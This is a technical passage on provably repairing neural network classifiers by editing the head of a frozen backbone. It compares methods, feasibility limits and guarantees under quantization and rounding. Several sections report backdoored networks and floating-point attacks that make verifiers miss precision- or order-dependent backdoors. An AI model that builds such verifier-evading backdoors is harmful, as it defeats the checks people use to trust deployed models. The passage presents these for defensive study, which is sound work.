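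They compared it with APRNN, which also ended up editing only the last layer, and with three training methods that edited the last three layers. DL2 adds the specification to the training loss, and SABR and STAPS are forms of certified training. Each training method ran in a loop with a verifier until the verifier confirmed all the regions. Accuracy and certified accuracy are for the full test set, and the similar images are 200 versions of the 50 images with other levels of fog.

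| Network and method | Regions repaired | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Similar images correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, original | 0 of 50 | 79.24% | 75.77% | | |
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.25% | 71.45% | 189 | 88 s |
| APRNN | 5 | 78.96% | 75.14% | 113 | 20 s |
| DL2 | 50 | 73.59% | 70.42% | 197 | 4,780 s |
| SABR | 50 | 57.10% | 52.72% | 200 | 38 s |
| STAPS | 50 | 57.38% | 54.26% | 197 | 15 s |
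| TinyImageNet, original | 0 of 50 | 28.85% | 20.46% | | |
| PREPARED | 50 | 28.16% | 16.80% | 149 | 663 s |
| APRNN | 12 | 28.75% | 18.61% | 115 | 417 s |
| DL2 | 47 | 22.83% | 15.06% | 190 | 14,400 s (time limit) |
| SABR | 50 | 20.24% | 13.38% | 192 | 230 s |
| STAPS | 50 | 20.84% | 13.14% | 191 | 112 s |

PREPARED repaired all 100 regions and lost 3.99 points of accuracy on CIFAR10 and 0.69 on TinyImageNet. SABR and STAPS were faster and corrected more of the similar images, most clearly on TinyImageNet, but they lost about 22 points of accuracy on CIFAR10 and 8 on TinyImageNet. APRNN preserved accuracy best but repaired few regions, probably because it can't list the corners of these boxes.

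The regions are small. Each CIFAR10 box has a radius of 0.5/255, which is half a brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the only 8-bit image it contains is the one at its centre. Apart from that image, the guarantee covers only images with values between the steps, which can arise when software resizes or normalizes images. The TinyImageNet boxes contain other 8-bit images, since each pixel value can move by one step.

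The networks also suited the method because earlier researchers had trained both with SABR, whose objective favors networks on which bound propagation gives narrow boxes. An ordinary network of the same size would probably have much looser enclosures, but Tao and Thakur didn't test one in this experiment.

### PREPARED on other networks

The only transformer in the experiments was a 12-layer BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The regions were sentences under small numerical changes, with a radius of 0.0001 or 0.0005. Tao and Thakur used only the sentences that DeepT could verify, 66 at the smaller radius and 26 at the larger. Of these, 60 and 24 were already certified, so PREPARED had to repair the other six and two while preserving the rest. It succeeded on all of them in 981 and 326 seconds, again by editing only the last layer. Accuracy fell from 84.07% to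 83.52% at the smaller radius and 82.42% at the larger. Neither DL2 nor APRNN fully succeeded at either radius, and three of their four runs ended with fewer certified sentences than before.

The largest set of tests came from the 2022 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. PREPARED repaired all 423 cases in which a network violated a single property, taking at most 45 seconds each. With a limit of 600 seconds, the loop with DL2 repaired 185 and the loop with APRNN repaired 117. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases, the DL2 loop in 45 and the APRNN loop in 48.

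In these tests, PREPARED edited between one and eight layers depending on the network, so the repairs weren't always limited to the head. The competition also provides no data for measuring accuracy, and a single property is often easy to satisfy by making the network worse on other inputs. For example, if the specification asks for one label over one region, raising that label's bias far enough always works, though PREPARED limited each change to 10.

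Tao and Thakur also trained a small convolutional network to model the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle and used PREPARED to impose physical constraints over the convex hull of the training inputs. The final edit, which changed the last three layers, reduced the error in conservation of mass from 1.59 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.42 × 10⁻¹², matching the error in the reference data. The prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

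The PREPARED experiments left out three of the competition's fifteen benchmarks. Two needed an activation function that PREPARED's implementation did not support. The third was VGG16, an ImageNet network, for which auto_LiRPA ran out of memory while computing bounds for the intermediate layers. PREPARED needs these bounds before it can set up its linear program, so freezing the backbone keeps the program small but doesn't avoid the computation needed to bound the backbone's features.

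## When fixed features rule out a repair

Sometimes no head meets the specification. Suppose the backbone gives photographs of a foggy street sign and a foggy parking meter the same feature vector. Every head then produces the same logits for both, so it labels at least one of them wrongly. Different photographs rarely have identical features, but there can also be sets of images that no head labels correctly even though all their feature vectors differ.

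### When a head can separate the labels

If a repair set has only two labels, A and B, only the difference between their logits matters, because raising both biases by the same amount can lift both logits above those of every other class. The logit of A minus the logit of B is an affine function of the feature vector, and it must be positive on every image labeled A and negative on every image labeled B.

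A repair exists exactly when the convex hulls of A's and B's feature vectors are disjoint. An affine function that is positive at several points is also positive at all their weighted averages, which make up their convex hull, and the same holds for negative values. If the hulls share a point, the difference between the scores for A and B would have to be both positive and negative there, so no head works. If the hulls don't meet, some hyperplane separates them without touching either, and its equation gives the weights and bias of a working head.

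For example, suppose class A has the feature vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class B has (1, 0) and (0, 1). All four vectors are different, but both convex hulls contain (0.5, 0.5), so no linear head classifies all four images correctly.

With three or more labels, the hulls of every pair of labels must be disjoint, but this isn't enough. These six images have two features each:

| Label | Feature vectors |
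|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) and (−2, −2) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) and (2, 0) |

Each hull is a line segment, and the three segments are arranged like the blades of a pinwheel and don't touch. A head that labels all six points correctly must give label 2 a higher logit than label 1 at (0, 1) and a lower one at (0, 2). The difference between two logits changes at a constant rate along a line, so label 2 must also have a higher logit than label 1 at (0, 0). The same argument along the lines from (0, 0) through (−1, −1) and (1, 0) shows that, at (0, 0), label 3 must have a higher logit than label 2, and label 1 a higher logit than label 3. No three numbers can satisfy all three inequalities, so no head labels all six points correctly. The toy head from earlier sections, with class weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), labels only the three points nearest the origin correctly.

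A simple rule covers many cases in which a repair does exist. Let μ_c be the mean feature vector of the images with label c, and give that label the logit

μ_c · v − |μ_c|²/2

This logit equals |v|²/2 − |v − μ_c|²/2. The first term is the same for every label, so the logit is highest for the label whose mean is closest to v. A repair therefore exists whenever each image in the repair set is closer to the mean of its own label than to the mean of any other label in the set.

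### Counting images against features

Small repair sets almost always have a solution. A set of feature vectors is affinely independent if none of them is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to 1. With p features, up to p + 1 vectors can be affinely independent. Each class has p + 1 adjustable numbers, its p weights and its bias, and if the vectors are affinely independent, these numbers can be set to produce any desired logits for that class. The head can therefore give every image a logit of 1 for its correct class and 0 for all others, whatever the labels are. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so this can work for up to 769 images.

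Beyond that, success depends on the features and the labels. A theorem by Johann Radon states that any p + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, so with 768 features, any 770 images have some labeling that no head can produce. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that for N points of which no p + 1 lie in one hyperplane, the fraction of two-label labelings that a linear rule can produce equals the probability that a fair coin lands heads at most p times in N − 1 tosses. This fraction is about 99% for 1,450 images, exactly half for 1,538, about 6% for 1,600 and less than 1 in 10^24 for 2,000.

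Nawas and colleagues found heads that repaired 10,000 images on both ViT-L/32 and DeiT, roughly 10 and 13 times as many images as the guarantee covers. Cover's count applies to two labels, so it can't be used to judge how surprising this is. The repair sets had 20 labels, which gave the head about 20 times as many parameters as one class has. But a solution wasn't guaranteed, so the features must have been favorable.

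One likely reason is that the 10,000 images came from only 100 photographs, each in 100 corrupted and rotated versions. If the versions of one photograph have nearly the same features, the head mostly has to separate 100 clusters, far fewer than 769. The effective number of clusters is likely higher, because heavy fog probably moves the features a long way. The repaired heads also did much better on corrupted versions of other photographs, which memorizing arbitrary labels would not explain, so the features seem to reflect the labels.

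The repairs with 400 labels used 2,000 different photographs, five per label, so near-duplicates can't explain them. Having so few images per label makes the repair easier. Even if the features were unrelated random numbers, each image would make up a fifth of its own label's mean, so its squared distance to that mean would on average be two thirds of its squared distance to any other mean. With 768 features, random variation would rarely close this gap, so the nearest-mean head would almost certainly work. With 500 images per label, this advantage nearly disappears.

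### What an infeasible program proves

If a linear program has no solution, a solver can prove it. By a result called Farkas's lemma, some of the program's inequalities, multiplied by non-negative numbers and added together, then give a contradiction. In the pinwheel example, take these inequalities:

- (1, 0) against label 3, (0, 1) against label 1 and (−1, −1) against label 2, each multiplied by 2;
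- (0, 2) against label 2, (−2, −2) against label 3 and (2, 0) against label 1, each multiplied by 1.

Adding the inequalities cancels all the weights and biases and leaves 0 ≥ 9m, which is impossible because the margin m is positive. Anyone can check this by addition, without trusting the solver.

With two labels, the multipliers describe a point that lies in both hulls. A certificate never needs more than p + 2 images, or 770 for a backbone with 768 features, so it can help with debugging by identifying a limited group of conflicting images. Some of these images may be mislabeled.

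A proof of infeasibility covers only the program as written. If the program also limits the size of the change, as PREPARED does, infeasibility shows only that no head within the limit works. Running out of memory, as the standard LP did above 700 images, does not show whether a repair exists.

When the program uses an enclosure of a region's features, it can be infeasible even though a correct head exists. Suppose the features of a region with label A fill the straight segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a single image with label B has features (0.2, 0.8). The box around the segment is the whole unit square, which contains (0.2, 0.8). The program then requires both labels at the same point, so it has no solution. But a head that picks B when v2 − v1 exceeds 0.3 classifies the entire segment and the image correctly. Splitting the segment in the middle gives two smaller boxes. In these boxes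 v2 − v1 is at most 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the image, so the program has a solution.

Sampling has the opposite weakness, because a head that is right on a finite list of images from a region may be wrong elsewhere in the region. If no head is right on every image in the list, though, no head is right on the whole region.

| What the program uses | If it finds a head | If it is infeasible |
|---|---|---|
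| Exact features of the listed images | The head is right on all of them | No head is right on all of them |
| Exact features of the corners of every linear piece | The head is right on the whole region | No head is right on the whole region |
| Exact features of a sample from the region | The rest of the region remains open | No head is right on the whole region |
| An enclosure of the region's features | The head is right on the whole region | The question remains open |

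Last-layer repair is complete for the cases in the top two rows, so if it is infeasible there, a repair has to change something besides the head.

### Editing the layer before the head

*WARP* freezes the transformer blocks of two text classifiers, BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT. It edits the layer just before the head, on the grounds that a two-class head has too few weights.

Comparing the number of texts with the number of features doesn't support this argument at the sizes tested. The largest repair set had 108 texts, plus 800 texts whose labels the repair had to preserve. For 908 points in general position, a linear rule on 768 features can produce almost every labeling. Real features may be so close together that the head would need a very large change, or the change might harm the classification of other texts. But the experiments compare WARP only with gradient-based training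 of the same layer or of the whole network, so they don't show how well a head-only repair would have worked.

Let v be the input to the edited layer, W its weights, b its bias and σ its activation function. The head receives σ(Wv + b), which isn't linear in W. WARP replaces σ by its tangent at the current value, which makes each margin approximately linear in the change to W. It then solves a quadratic program for a small change that gives every repair text a margin of at least 1.0 and every text to be preserved a margin of at least 0.3. The program allows margins below the 1.0 target but penalizes the shortfall. WARP applies the change, computes new tangents and solves again until every repair text has the required margin under σ itself. This took four to six rounds and between 9 and 77 seconds.

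To keep the program small, WARP lets the layer's output change along only two directions in each round, which leaves 2 × 768 = 1,536 unknowns. The paper gives the number as 3,072, but its formula yields 1,536, which is also the number of weights in the head that WARP avoids editing. If WARP has an advantage over editing the head, it must come from something other than the number of unknowns, such as the new directions in each round or the slope of σ, which differs from text to text.

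The tangent also creates a problem for BERT, whose layer uses tanh. Because tanh is almost flat for large inputs, changes to W barely move the logits. WARP measures this sensitivity and, before the repair, trains both the layer and the head for up to 30 steps on eight extra examples, then keeps the weights from the step with the highest sensitivity. The head is therefore fixed only during the repair itself.

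The guarantee for the repair texts is exact because WARP stops only after checking their margins on the real network. For the preserved texts, the margins rely on the tangent approximation. In the two sentiment experiments, 2 and 14 of the 800 preserved texts ended with margins slightly below 0.3, though all kept their labels.

WARP also guarantees the label for every vector within a small distance of v. The radius is the margin divided by 2L, where L is the product of the two layers' largest stretching factors. Because the margin compares two logits, it can change up to √2 times as fast as L, the limit the paper assumes. The certificate still holds because dividing by 2 leaves enough room. It covers changes to v but not to the words. Under random changes to v, labels typically flipped only at 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT.

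All four repairs produced correct outputs on every repair text and every preserved text. The table shows accuracy before and after repair on other ordinary texts and on other adversarial texts, which attackers had altered to cause errors.

| Model and task | Ordinary texts | Adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 98.2% → 91.4% | 22.3% → 69.0% |
| BERT, sentiment | 98.5% → 92.7% | 23.2% → 64.7% |
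| DistilBERT, entailment | 99.2% → 83.8% | 37.4% → 44.1% |
| BERT, entailment | 99.0% → 86.2% | 39.3% → 47.9% |

The drawdown of 6 to 15 points is far larger than the LP's drawdown on vision transformers, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Without any texts to preserve, accuracy on ordinary sentiment texts fell to about 1%, which means the two-label classifier had reversed its answers. That is an easy way to fix a repair set made up entirely of errors. Preserving 2,400 texts instead of 800 raised accuracy on ordinary texts to over 95% but lowered it on adversarial texts by about 4 to 5 points.

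### Moving the features to suit the head

The opposite approach keeps the final classifier fixed and edits the feature extractor, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) do with ProRepair in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement*. They argue that large changes to the last layers shift the boundaries between classes, which makes the network worse on images it already handled well.

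The preimage of a label is the set of feature vectors that the classifier gives that label. For each wrongly labeled image, ProRepair looks for a small box inside the correct label's preimage, near the image's current features. In the toy head, class 2 wins when the second feature exceeds the first. For an image with features (2, 1) and true class 2, ProRepair draws a box of radius 0.1 around (2, 1), moves the center to the corner that violates this condition least, and repeats. After six moves the center is (1.4, 1.6), and the box around it lies inside the preimage.

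ProRepair then changes the weights of the feature extractor by gradient descent to pull the image's features toward the center of its box. Once the features are within the box's radius of the center, the label must be correct. The method checks every image before it returns a network, so the result is sound. But gradient descent may fail, so ProRepair isn't complete.

This gives up the frozen backbone, but it can separate images whose features collide.

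The largest networks in its tests were ResNet18 and VGG16, and the guarantee for them covers only listed images. The networks contained backdoors, which means an attacker had trained them to give a chosen label to any image with a certain trigger pattern. Each repair set had 50 images with the trigger. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images, then on images with the trigger that were not in the repair set, for four of the 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs.

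| Network, dataset and attack | Before | ProRepair | APRNN | PRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, GTSRB, BadNets | 98.6 / 7.4 | 98.6 / 98.4 | 92.4 / 19.0 | 84.6 / 23.0 |
| ResNet18, GTSRB, Blend | 98.5 / 1.2 | 97.2 / 89.8 | 58.5 / 6.6 | 62.0 / 9.8 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10, BadNets | 93.6 / 12.1 | 90.5 / 89.8 | 92.9 / 30.2 | 92.4 / 36.6 |
| VGG11, CIFAR10, TrojanNN | 91.7 / 10.0 | 89.8 / 54.7 | 52.7 / 24.5 | 23.8 / 20.1 |

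ProRepair fixed all 50 images in every combination, usually in one or two seconds. APRNN's linear program was infeasible in two combinations, and PRDNN ran out of memory in three. A repair was possible in the two combinations where APRNN failed, since ProRepair succeeded on the same networks. The comparison doesn't show how a head-only repair would have done, because APRNN and PRDNN can edit several of the last layers.

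ProRepair searches a region for an image that the network gets wrong, repairs it, and uses a verifier to check the whole region. If the check fails, it splits the region along one input dimension and tries again, up to a limit of 10,000 parts. It chooses the dimension whose range has the largest estimated effect on the violated requirements. When Ma and colleagues split along the widest dimension instead, two of 36 repairs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks failed and the average number of steps rose from 150 to 358.

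With the better choice, ProRepair repaired all 36 of these small networks, while APRNN repaired eight. The image networks in the region tests were also small. On CIFAR10, where an image has 3,072 pixel values, ProRepair repaired all 50 boxes in which 20 values could vary and 41 of 50 in which 160 could. It also repaired 49 of 50 boxes in which all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit could change by up to 0.001, which is about a quarter of a brightness step in an 8-bit image if brightness runs from 0 to 1. ProRepair no longer depends on the number of corners, but the verifier still limits the size of the regions and networks it can handle.

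### Adding patches

PatchPro, introduced by Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, leaves every original weight unchanged. It adds a small fully connected network, called a patch, for each region that needs repair. Each region is a box of images around a given photograph. An indicator detects when an input lies in one of these boxes, and the repaired network then adds the corresponding patch's output to the original logits.

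PatchPro trains each patch with the verifier DeepPoly, which computes an upper limit on how far each wrong label's logit can exceed the correct label's inside the box. The training loss is the sum of the positive limits. A loss of zero proves that no image in the box can get a wrong label. When training stalls, PatchPro splits the box into smaller parts, as ProRepair does. If it reaches its maximum number of rounds before the loss reaches zero, it returns a network without the full guarantee.

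This can give different outputs for two photographs with the same feature vector, which no head can do. If their boxes don't overlap, the indicator distinguishes them by their pixels and adds a different patch to each. The backbone and head stay frozen, but the repaired network no longer has the original architecture, because its output now depends on more than the features.

Patches can be too specific to fix similar errors. REASSURE adds one patch for each faulty input. In Ma and colleagues' tests on corrupted handwritten digits, it left accuracy on ordinary digits unchanged at 96.29%, but raised accuracy on similar corrupted digits only from 75.26% to 75.39%. The repair took 32 minutes on average. To avoid this lack of generalization, PatchPro also uses a heuristic to assign patches to inputs outside all the boxes. This may correct more errors, but the repair isn't guaranteed for those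 inputs, and the added patches can also change correct labels.

Chi and colleagues report provable repairs in 100% of cases on several datasets with high-dimensional images. These guarantees apply only inside the boxes. For instance, a fog line that leaves its box would need more boxes along the way, each with its own patch.

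## What the guarantee covers when it depends on the backbone

In a head-only repair over a region, such as the fog line, let Z be the enclosure of the region's features.

1. **Enclosure premise:** the backbone maps every image in the region to a vector in Z.
2. **Head premise:** the new head gives the right label to every vector in Z.
3. **Conclusion:** the repaired network gives the right label to every image in the region.

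The conclusion follows whenever both premises hold, so the guarantee can fail only if one of them is false.

The LP solver establishes the head premise, and anyone can check the result without trusting the solver. If Z is a box, the check evaluates the worst-margin formula for each rival class. For ViT-B/16 this takes about 1.5 million multiplications per region, few enough to do in exact arithmetic.

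The enclosure premise is harder to check because it depends on every layer of the backbone. A bound propagation tool usually establishes it, so a reader has to trust that tool or repeat the computation with another one. For a single image, Z contains one vector, so running the backbone once is enough.

### When the deployed backbone differs from the analyzed one

Z encloses the features of one particular backbone, so the guarantee may no longer hold if a vendor later fine-tunes that backbone on new data. In the toy head with two features, the repair for a box of radius 0.1 around (2, 1) gave class 2 the weights (0.35, 1.35) and the bias 0.35. If fine-tuning moves the features of one image in the region to (2.3, 0.8), which is outside the box, class 1 gets a logit of 2.3 and class 2 gets 2.235. The head then misclassifies the image again, even though its weights and biases haven't changed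 since the repair.

Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, usually moves the features much less. If each feature shifts by at most δ, the worst margin over a box falls by at most

δ · (|a_1| + … + |a_p|)

where a is the weight difference between the correct class and a rival. In the toy example the absolute values sum to 2 and the worst margin is 0.2, so the repair survives any shift below 0.1. Large heads are more sensitive. With 768 features and weight differences of 0.05 each, a shift of 0.01 in every feature can reduce the margin by 0.38. A repair can allow for quantization in advance by adding δ to the radii of Z, provided someone can prove a value for δ. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points to differential verification as a way to bound the gap between a network and its quantized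 version over a region, though these methods assume that both run in exact arithmetic.

Changes to image preprocessing are easier to miss, because the weights stay the same. Before an image reaches the backbone, software decodes the compressed file, resizes it and converts its colors. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that accuracy drops when a network runs with a different decoder from the one used in training. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) found visible differences between images resized by different libraries using the same method. Leaving out a step does more damage. In *MLModelScope* (2020), skipping the usual center crop changed ImageNet accuracy by between 1.45% and 7.5%, depending on the model.

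If the image decoder changes, the argument about Z remains valid but may no longer apply to the photograph. The specification lists arrays of pixel values, and the new decoder turns the same file into a different array. A repair at a single point doesn't cover the new array. A box covers it if no pixel value has moved further than the box's radius, so small boxes around photographs are useful even when nobody expects an attack. The TinyImageNet boxes that PREPARED repaired would cover a shift of one brightness step, but its CIFAR10 boxes would not.

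### Verified networks that failed through rounding

Most proofs about networks treat every quantity as a real number, but computers round after each operation. The result can depend on the precision and the order of the additions. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, the default in most machine learning libraries, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a proof. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR10 and picked 32 images from each dataset for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved that no small change to the pixels could alter the label. They darkened each image until the proof only just held, then searched for a nearby image on which rounding changed the prediction. Across five implementations of convolution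 available in PyTorch, the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Darkening the digits mattered because it removed the slack in the proof. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, could prove 29 of the 32 original digits safe but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for them.

A repair LP also usually leaves the hardest region with a worst margin over Z of exactly m. If Z is loose, the worst vector in Z may not come from any image, so the real images may have margins above m. If Z is exact, as it is when a program lists the linear pieces, the worst image has no margin beyond m.

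Rounding in the head sets a lower limit for m. Standard error analysis bounds the rounding error of a sum of 769 terms in 32-bit arithmetic by about 0.00005 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. If that sum is 100, each logit can be off by about 0.005, so a comparison of two logits needs a margin of about 0.01. In 16-bit arithmetic, the bound on each logit's error is about 60, which is too large to be useful, although real errors are usually far smaller because many cancel. These figures exclude rounding in the backbone.

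Rounding rarely matters for ordinary networks and region sizes. Murray tested a formally verified certifier on three networks trained on digits, clothing images and CIFAR10. Certificates could be refuted for regions with radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no 8-bit image that contradicted a certificate for a test image.

Murray then added a bias of one million to every unit in the digit network's last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the network, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of test digits correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found a nearby image with a different predicted label. The same change to the CIFAR10 network produced 370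 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks whose behavior depends on how they are run. Added units compute sums like the one above, and the result switches on a backdoor. One network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU in PyTorch, had 0.11% accuracy on one image at a time and 98.11% on batches of ten, because the batch size changes the order of the additions. All ten verifier configurations tested, including DeepPoly, one of the tools that supply enclosures for PREPARED, missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the order backdoors.

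These attacks require control over the weights, so a company that repairs its own backbone faces little risk from them. A client who downloads a frozen backbone from a vendor and repairs only the head is more exposed, because every weight before the head comes from the vendor.

### Making the enclosure cover the real arithmetic

One remedy is to bound the gap between exact and rounded execution over the whole region and widen Z accordingly. Murray does the equivalent for certification, requiring the margin to exceed a rounding bound as well as the largest change that the region can cause. This requirement lowered the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified from 95.40% to 95.17% on the digit network and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR10. Tightening the bound with measurements from a 64-bit run raised the CIFAR10 share to 27.52%. Accounting for 32-bit rounding reduced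 DeepPoly's share on CIFAR10 from 41.26% to 3.00%, even with a calculation that undercounted the rounding.

Murray's theory covers fully connected networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding, such as ReLU. It doesn't yet cover GELU or residual connections, so it can't be applied to a vision transformer. Murray reports that the other verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic either work only on small networks or lose most of their certificates at 32-bit precision.

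Such a bound must also account for the arithmetic the deployed network uses. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), standard exchange formats such as ONNX don't record enough detail to determine it. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. A useful certificate for a repaired network would name the exact backbone file, numerical precision, library, hardware, and preprocessing code.

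Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds hold for the deployed network if the bound calculation follows the network's exact order of operations and rounding rules. But this only helps if the order is always the same, and in practice it often varies between runs.

### The cost of checking again

How much work a change requires depends on what changed and on whether the guarantee covers points or regions.

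| Change | Repair at listed images | Repair over regions |
|---|---|---|
| New head, same backbone | Apply the head to the stored features | Evaluate the worst margins on the stored enclosures |
| New backbone weights or precision | Run the network on every image | Compute every enclosure again, then evaluate the margins |
| New preprocessing | Run the network on every image file | Check that the new pixel arrays still lie in the regions |

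After a backbone update, checking the listed images takes one run of the network per image, so checking a repair set of 10,000 images takes less compute than an ordinary ImageNet validation run. If some images fail, the LP has to run again. On DeiT, Nawas and colleagues needed 2,576 seconds to repair 10,000 images with 20 labels.

A tool must push each region through the whole backbone again. This is quick for small networks. A version of DeepPoly took 0.09 to 0.55 seconds per region on a GPU for the fully connected networks in Murray's tests. But the enclosure computation for VGG16, a larger backbone, ran out of memory in the PREPARED experiments. A fog line needs a new enclosure for every segment, and a method that lists linear pieces has to find them all again because the bends have moved.

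If a new enclosure lies inside the old one, the head premise still holds and needs no further check. Otherwise, the worst-margin formula shows whether the current head still works, and the LP has to compute a new head only if it doesn't.

### Guarantees about features and guarantees about images

The head premise alone is already a guarantee, but it covers feature vectors instead of images. For example, a head that gives class l a margin M over class i at a vector v also prefers l to i at every vector closer to v than

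M / ‖w_l − w_i‖

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. The smallest such distance over all rival classes is the radius of a ball in which the label is certain. In the toy repair for the single image (2, 1), the margin over class 1 is 0.2 and the weight difference is (−0.7, 1.3), so this distance is about 0.135. Computing it takes one division per rival class, even for the largest backbone.

However, such a ball may contain almost no features of real images. The guarantee still holds in the rest of the ball, but it covers no image there. The last layer of a vision transformer's backbone subtracts the mean from the 768 features, then multiplies each by a fixed number and adds another. If we undo the scaling and shifting, the features of every image sum to zero, so all feature vectors lie in one hyperplane and nearly all of the ball lies outside it. In ResNet152 and VGG19 the features are never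 negative, so no image has features in the part of a ball where any feature is negative.

The ball can also miss images that look almost the same as the original. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can flip a network's prediction. Since the head's prediction depends only on the features and is guaranteed inside the ball, any change that flips it must have moved the features out of the ball.

To turn the ball into a guarantee about images, we need a limit on how far the backbone can move the features. Suppose that changing an image by a distance ε moves its features by at most L·ε. Then the label stays the same as long as

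M > ‖w_l − w_i‖ · L · ε

for every rival class i. Murray's certifiers use a version of this inequality for whole networks. The simplest way to find L is to multiply the largest stretching factors of all the layers, but the product grows quickly with depth. If a backbone has 24 layers that can each stretch distances by up to 1.5, L is about 16,800. The toy ball of radius 0.135 then covers only images within a distance of 0.000008 of the original. One brightness step in a single pixel is a distance of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee covers no other 8-bit image. The real backbone may stretch distances far less than this, but the product can't show it.

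### Is a point guarantee more than a passed test?

For a finite repair set, running the repaired network on every image gives the same assurance as the LP's proof. Testing on the deployed machine gives slightly more, because it includes that machine's real preprocessing and rounding. Such a test is the only guarantee for PRoViT's fine-tuning variant.

A comparison with a lookup table strengthens the objection. Tao and colleagues stored 100 foggy digit images and their labels in a hash table that overrides the network whenever one of those exact images appears. They compared it with three repair methods on a three-layer network. APRNN and PRDNN edited inner layers in this test, so neither repair was head-only.

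| Method | Drawdown | Generalization | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 1.28 points | 31.53 points | 5 s |
| PRDNN | 2.13 points | 23.34 points | 187 s |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 s |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 s |

All four methods classified every listed digit correctly. The lookup table was the fastest and had no drawdown, but it is useless for a self-driving car, whose camera will never capture exactly the same image of a foggy street sign again. Meeting a point specification is therefore of little use unless the repair also helps on other images, and the proof doesn't cover those.

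One reply is that the LP finds the smallest change to the head, which a test can't establish. Only experiments, though, can show whether this change preserves the network's other behavior. When Nawas and colleagues repaired images with 400 labels on ViT-L/32, the LP reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.12 points, while fine-tuning reduced it by 5.71. But fine-tuning raised accuracy on images similar to the repaired ones by 11.49 points, about twice the LP's 5.43.

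The LP can also prove that no head satisfies the repair constraints, while a fine-tuning run that never finishes doesn't show whether such a head exists. A lookup table can always store the required labels, but it doesn't show whether the backbone's features separate them.

A head-only repair also adds no running time or memory, because the new head is the same size as the old one. This advantage is small for a point repair, since the lookup table raised the time for 10,000 digits only from 0.2 to 0.26 seconds, and the difference would be negligible next to the running time of a large backbone. REASSURE added far more overhead. Repairing 500 linear pieces of another digit network increased its parameters from 150,210 to about 318 million, and the repaired network needed a minute and 8 GB of GPU memory to classify one image.

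A stronger reply is that the margin also protects images beyond those listed. A hash table recognizes only exact matches, so it fails if a decoder changes one pixel value by one step. A repaired head still gives the right label if the features move by less than the distance to the decision boundary. Without a bound on the backbone, however, nobody can say how many images this protection covers.

The objection fails for regions, because no one can test infinitely many images. Tao and colleagues built a lookup function for polytopes that solves a linear program for each new input to decide whether it lies in one of the repaired regions. It took no time to prepare and caused no drawdown, but its running time grew with the number of corners. It also left the network's errors on other foggy images of the digit 8 unchanged, while APRNN's repair raised accuracy on them by 60.98 points.

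### What a new head cannot add

Suppose a backbone gives clear street signs the features (2, 0) and clear parking meters (0, 0). If fog adds 3 to the second feature of every image, a head that uses only the first feature labels all the signs and meters correctly, foggy or clear. With this new head, fog doesn't change the network's labels, though it still changes the backbone's features. If fog instead subtracts 2 from the first feature of the signs, a foggy sign has the same features as a clear meter, so every head gives them the same label. A head that ignores a direction in feature space loses all the information in that direction.

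The same limit applies when the features don't quite collide. Let D be the shortest distance between the convex hulls of the features of two labels, A and B. Suppose a head keeps every vector of both labels at least ρ away from the boundary between them. With a = w_A − w_B, the A-minus-B margin is at least ρ·‖a‖ throughout A's hull and at most −ρ·‖a‖ throughout B's. It therefore differs by at least 2ρ·‖a‖ between the two closest points of the hulls. Moving a distance D can change the margin by at most D·‖a‖, so

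ρ ≤ D/2

The backbone fixes the distance D, so no choice of head weights can make the labels safe against feature shifts larger than D/2. Increasing the required margin m doesn't help, because scaling up the head's weights satisfies a larger m without moving the boundary. If fog moves a sign's features further than D/2 toward the meters, the foggy signs need to be in the specification, and adding them to A's hull may reduce D further.

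Changing this requires a backbone whose features shift less under fog or are further apart for different labels. The backbone would have to be trained or its weights edited, and every enclosure would then have to be recomputed.

### What freezing makes easier

A frozen backbone leaves other heads untouched and makes each repair easy to undo. PRoViT's repair of 14 labels on ViT-B/16 changes at most 10,766 parameters, so a 43-kilobyte file of the old values is enough to restore the original network exactly.

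Features and enclosures also remain valid from one repair to the next. The features of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images take up about 154 megabytes for a backbone with 768 features, stored as 32-bit numbers. Once these are saved, measuring a new head's drawdown takes a matrix multiplication instead of 50,000 runs of the backbone.

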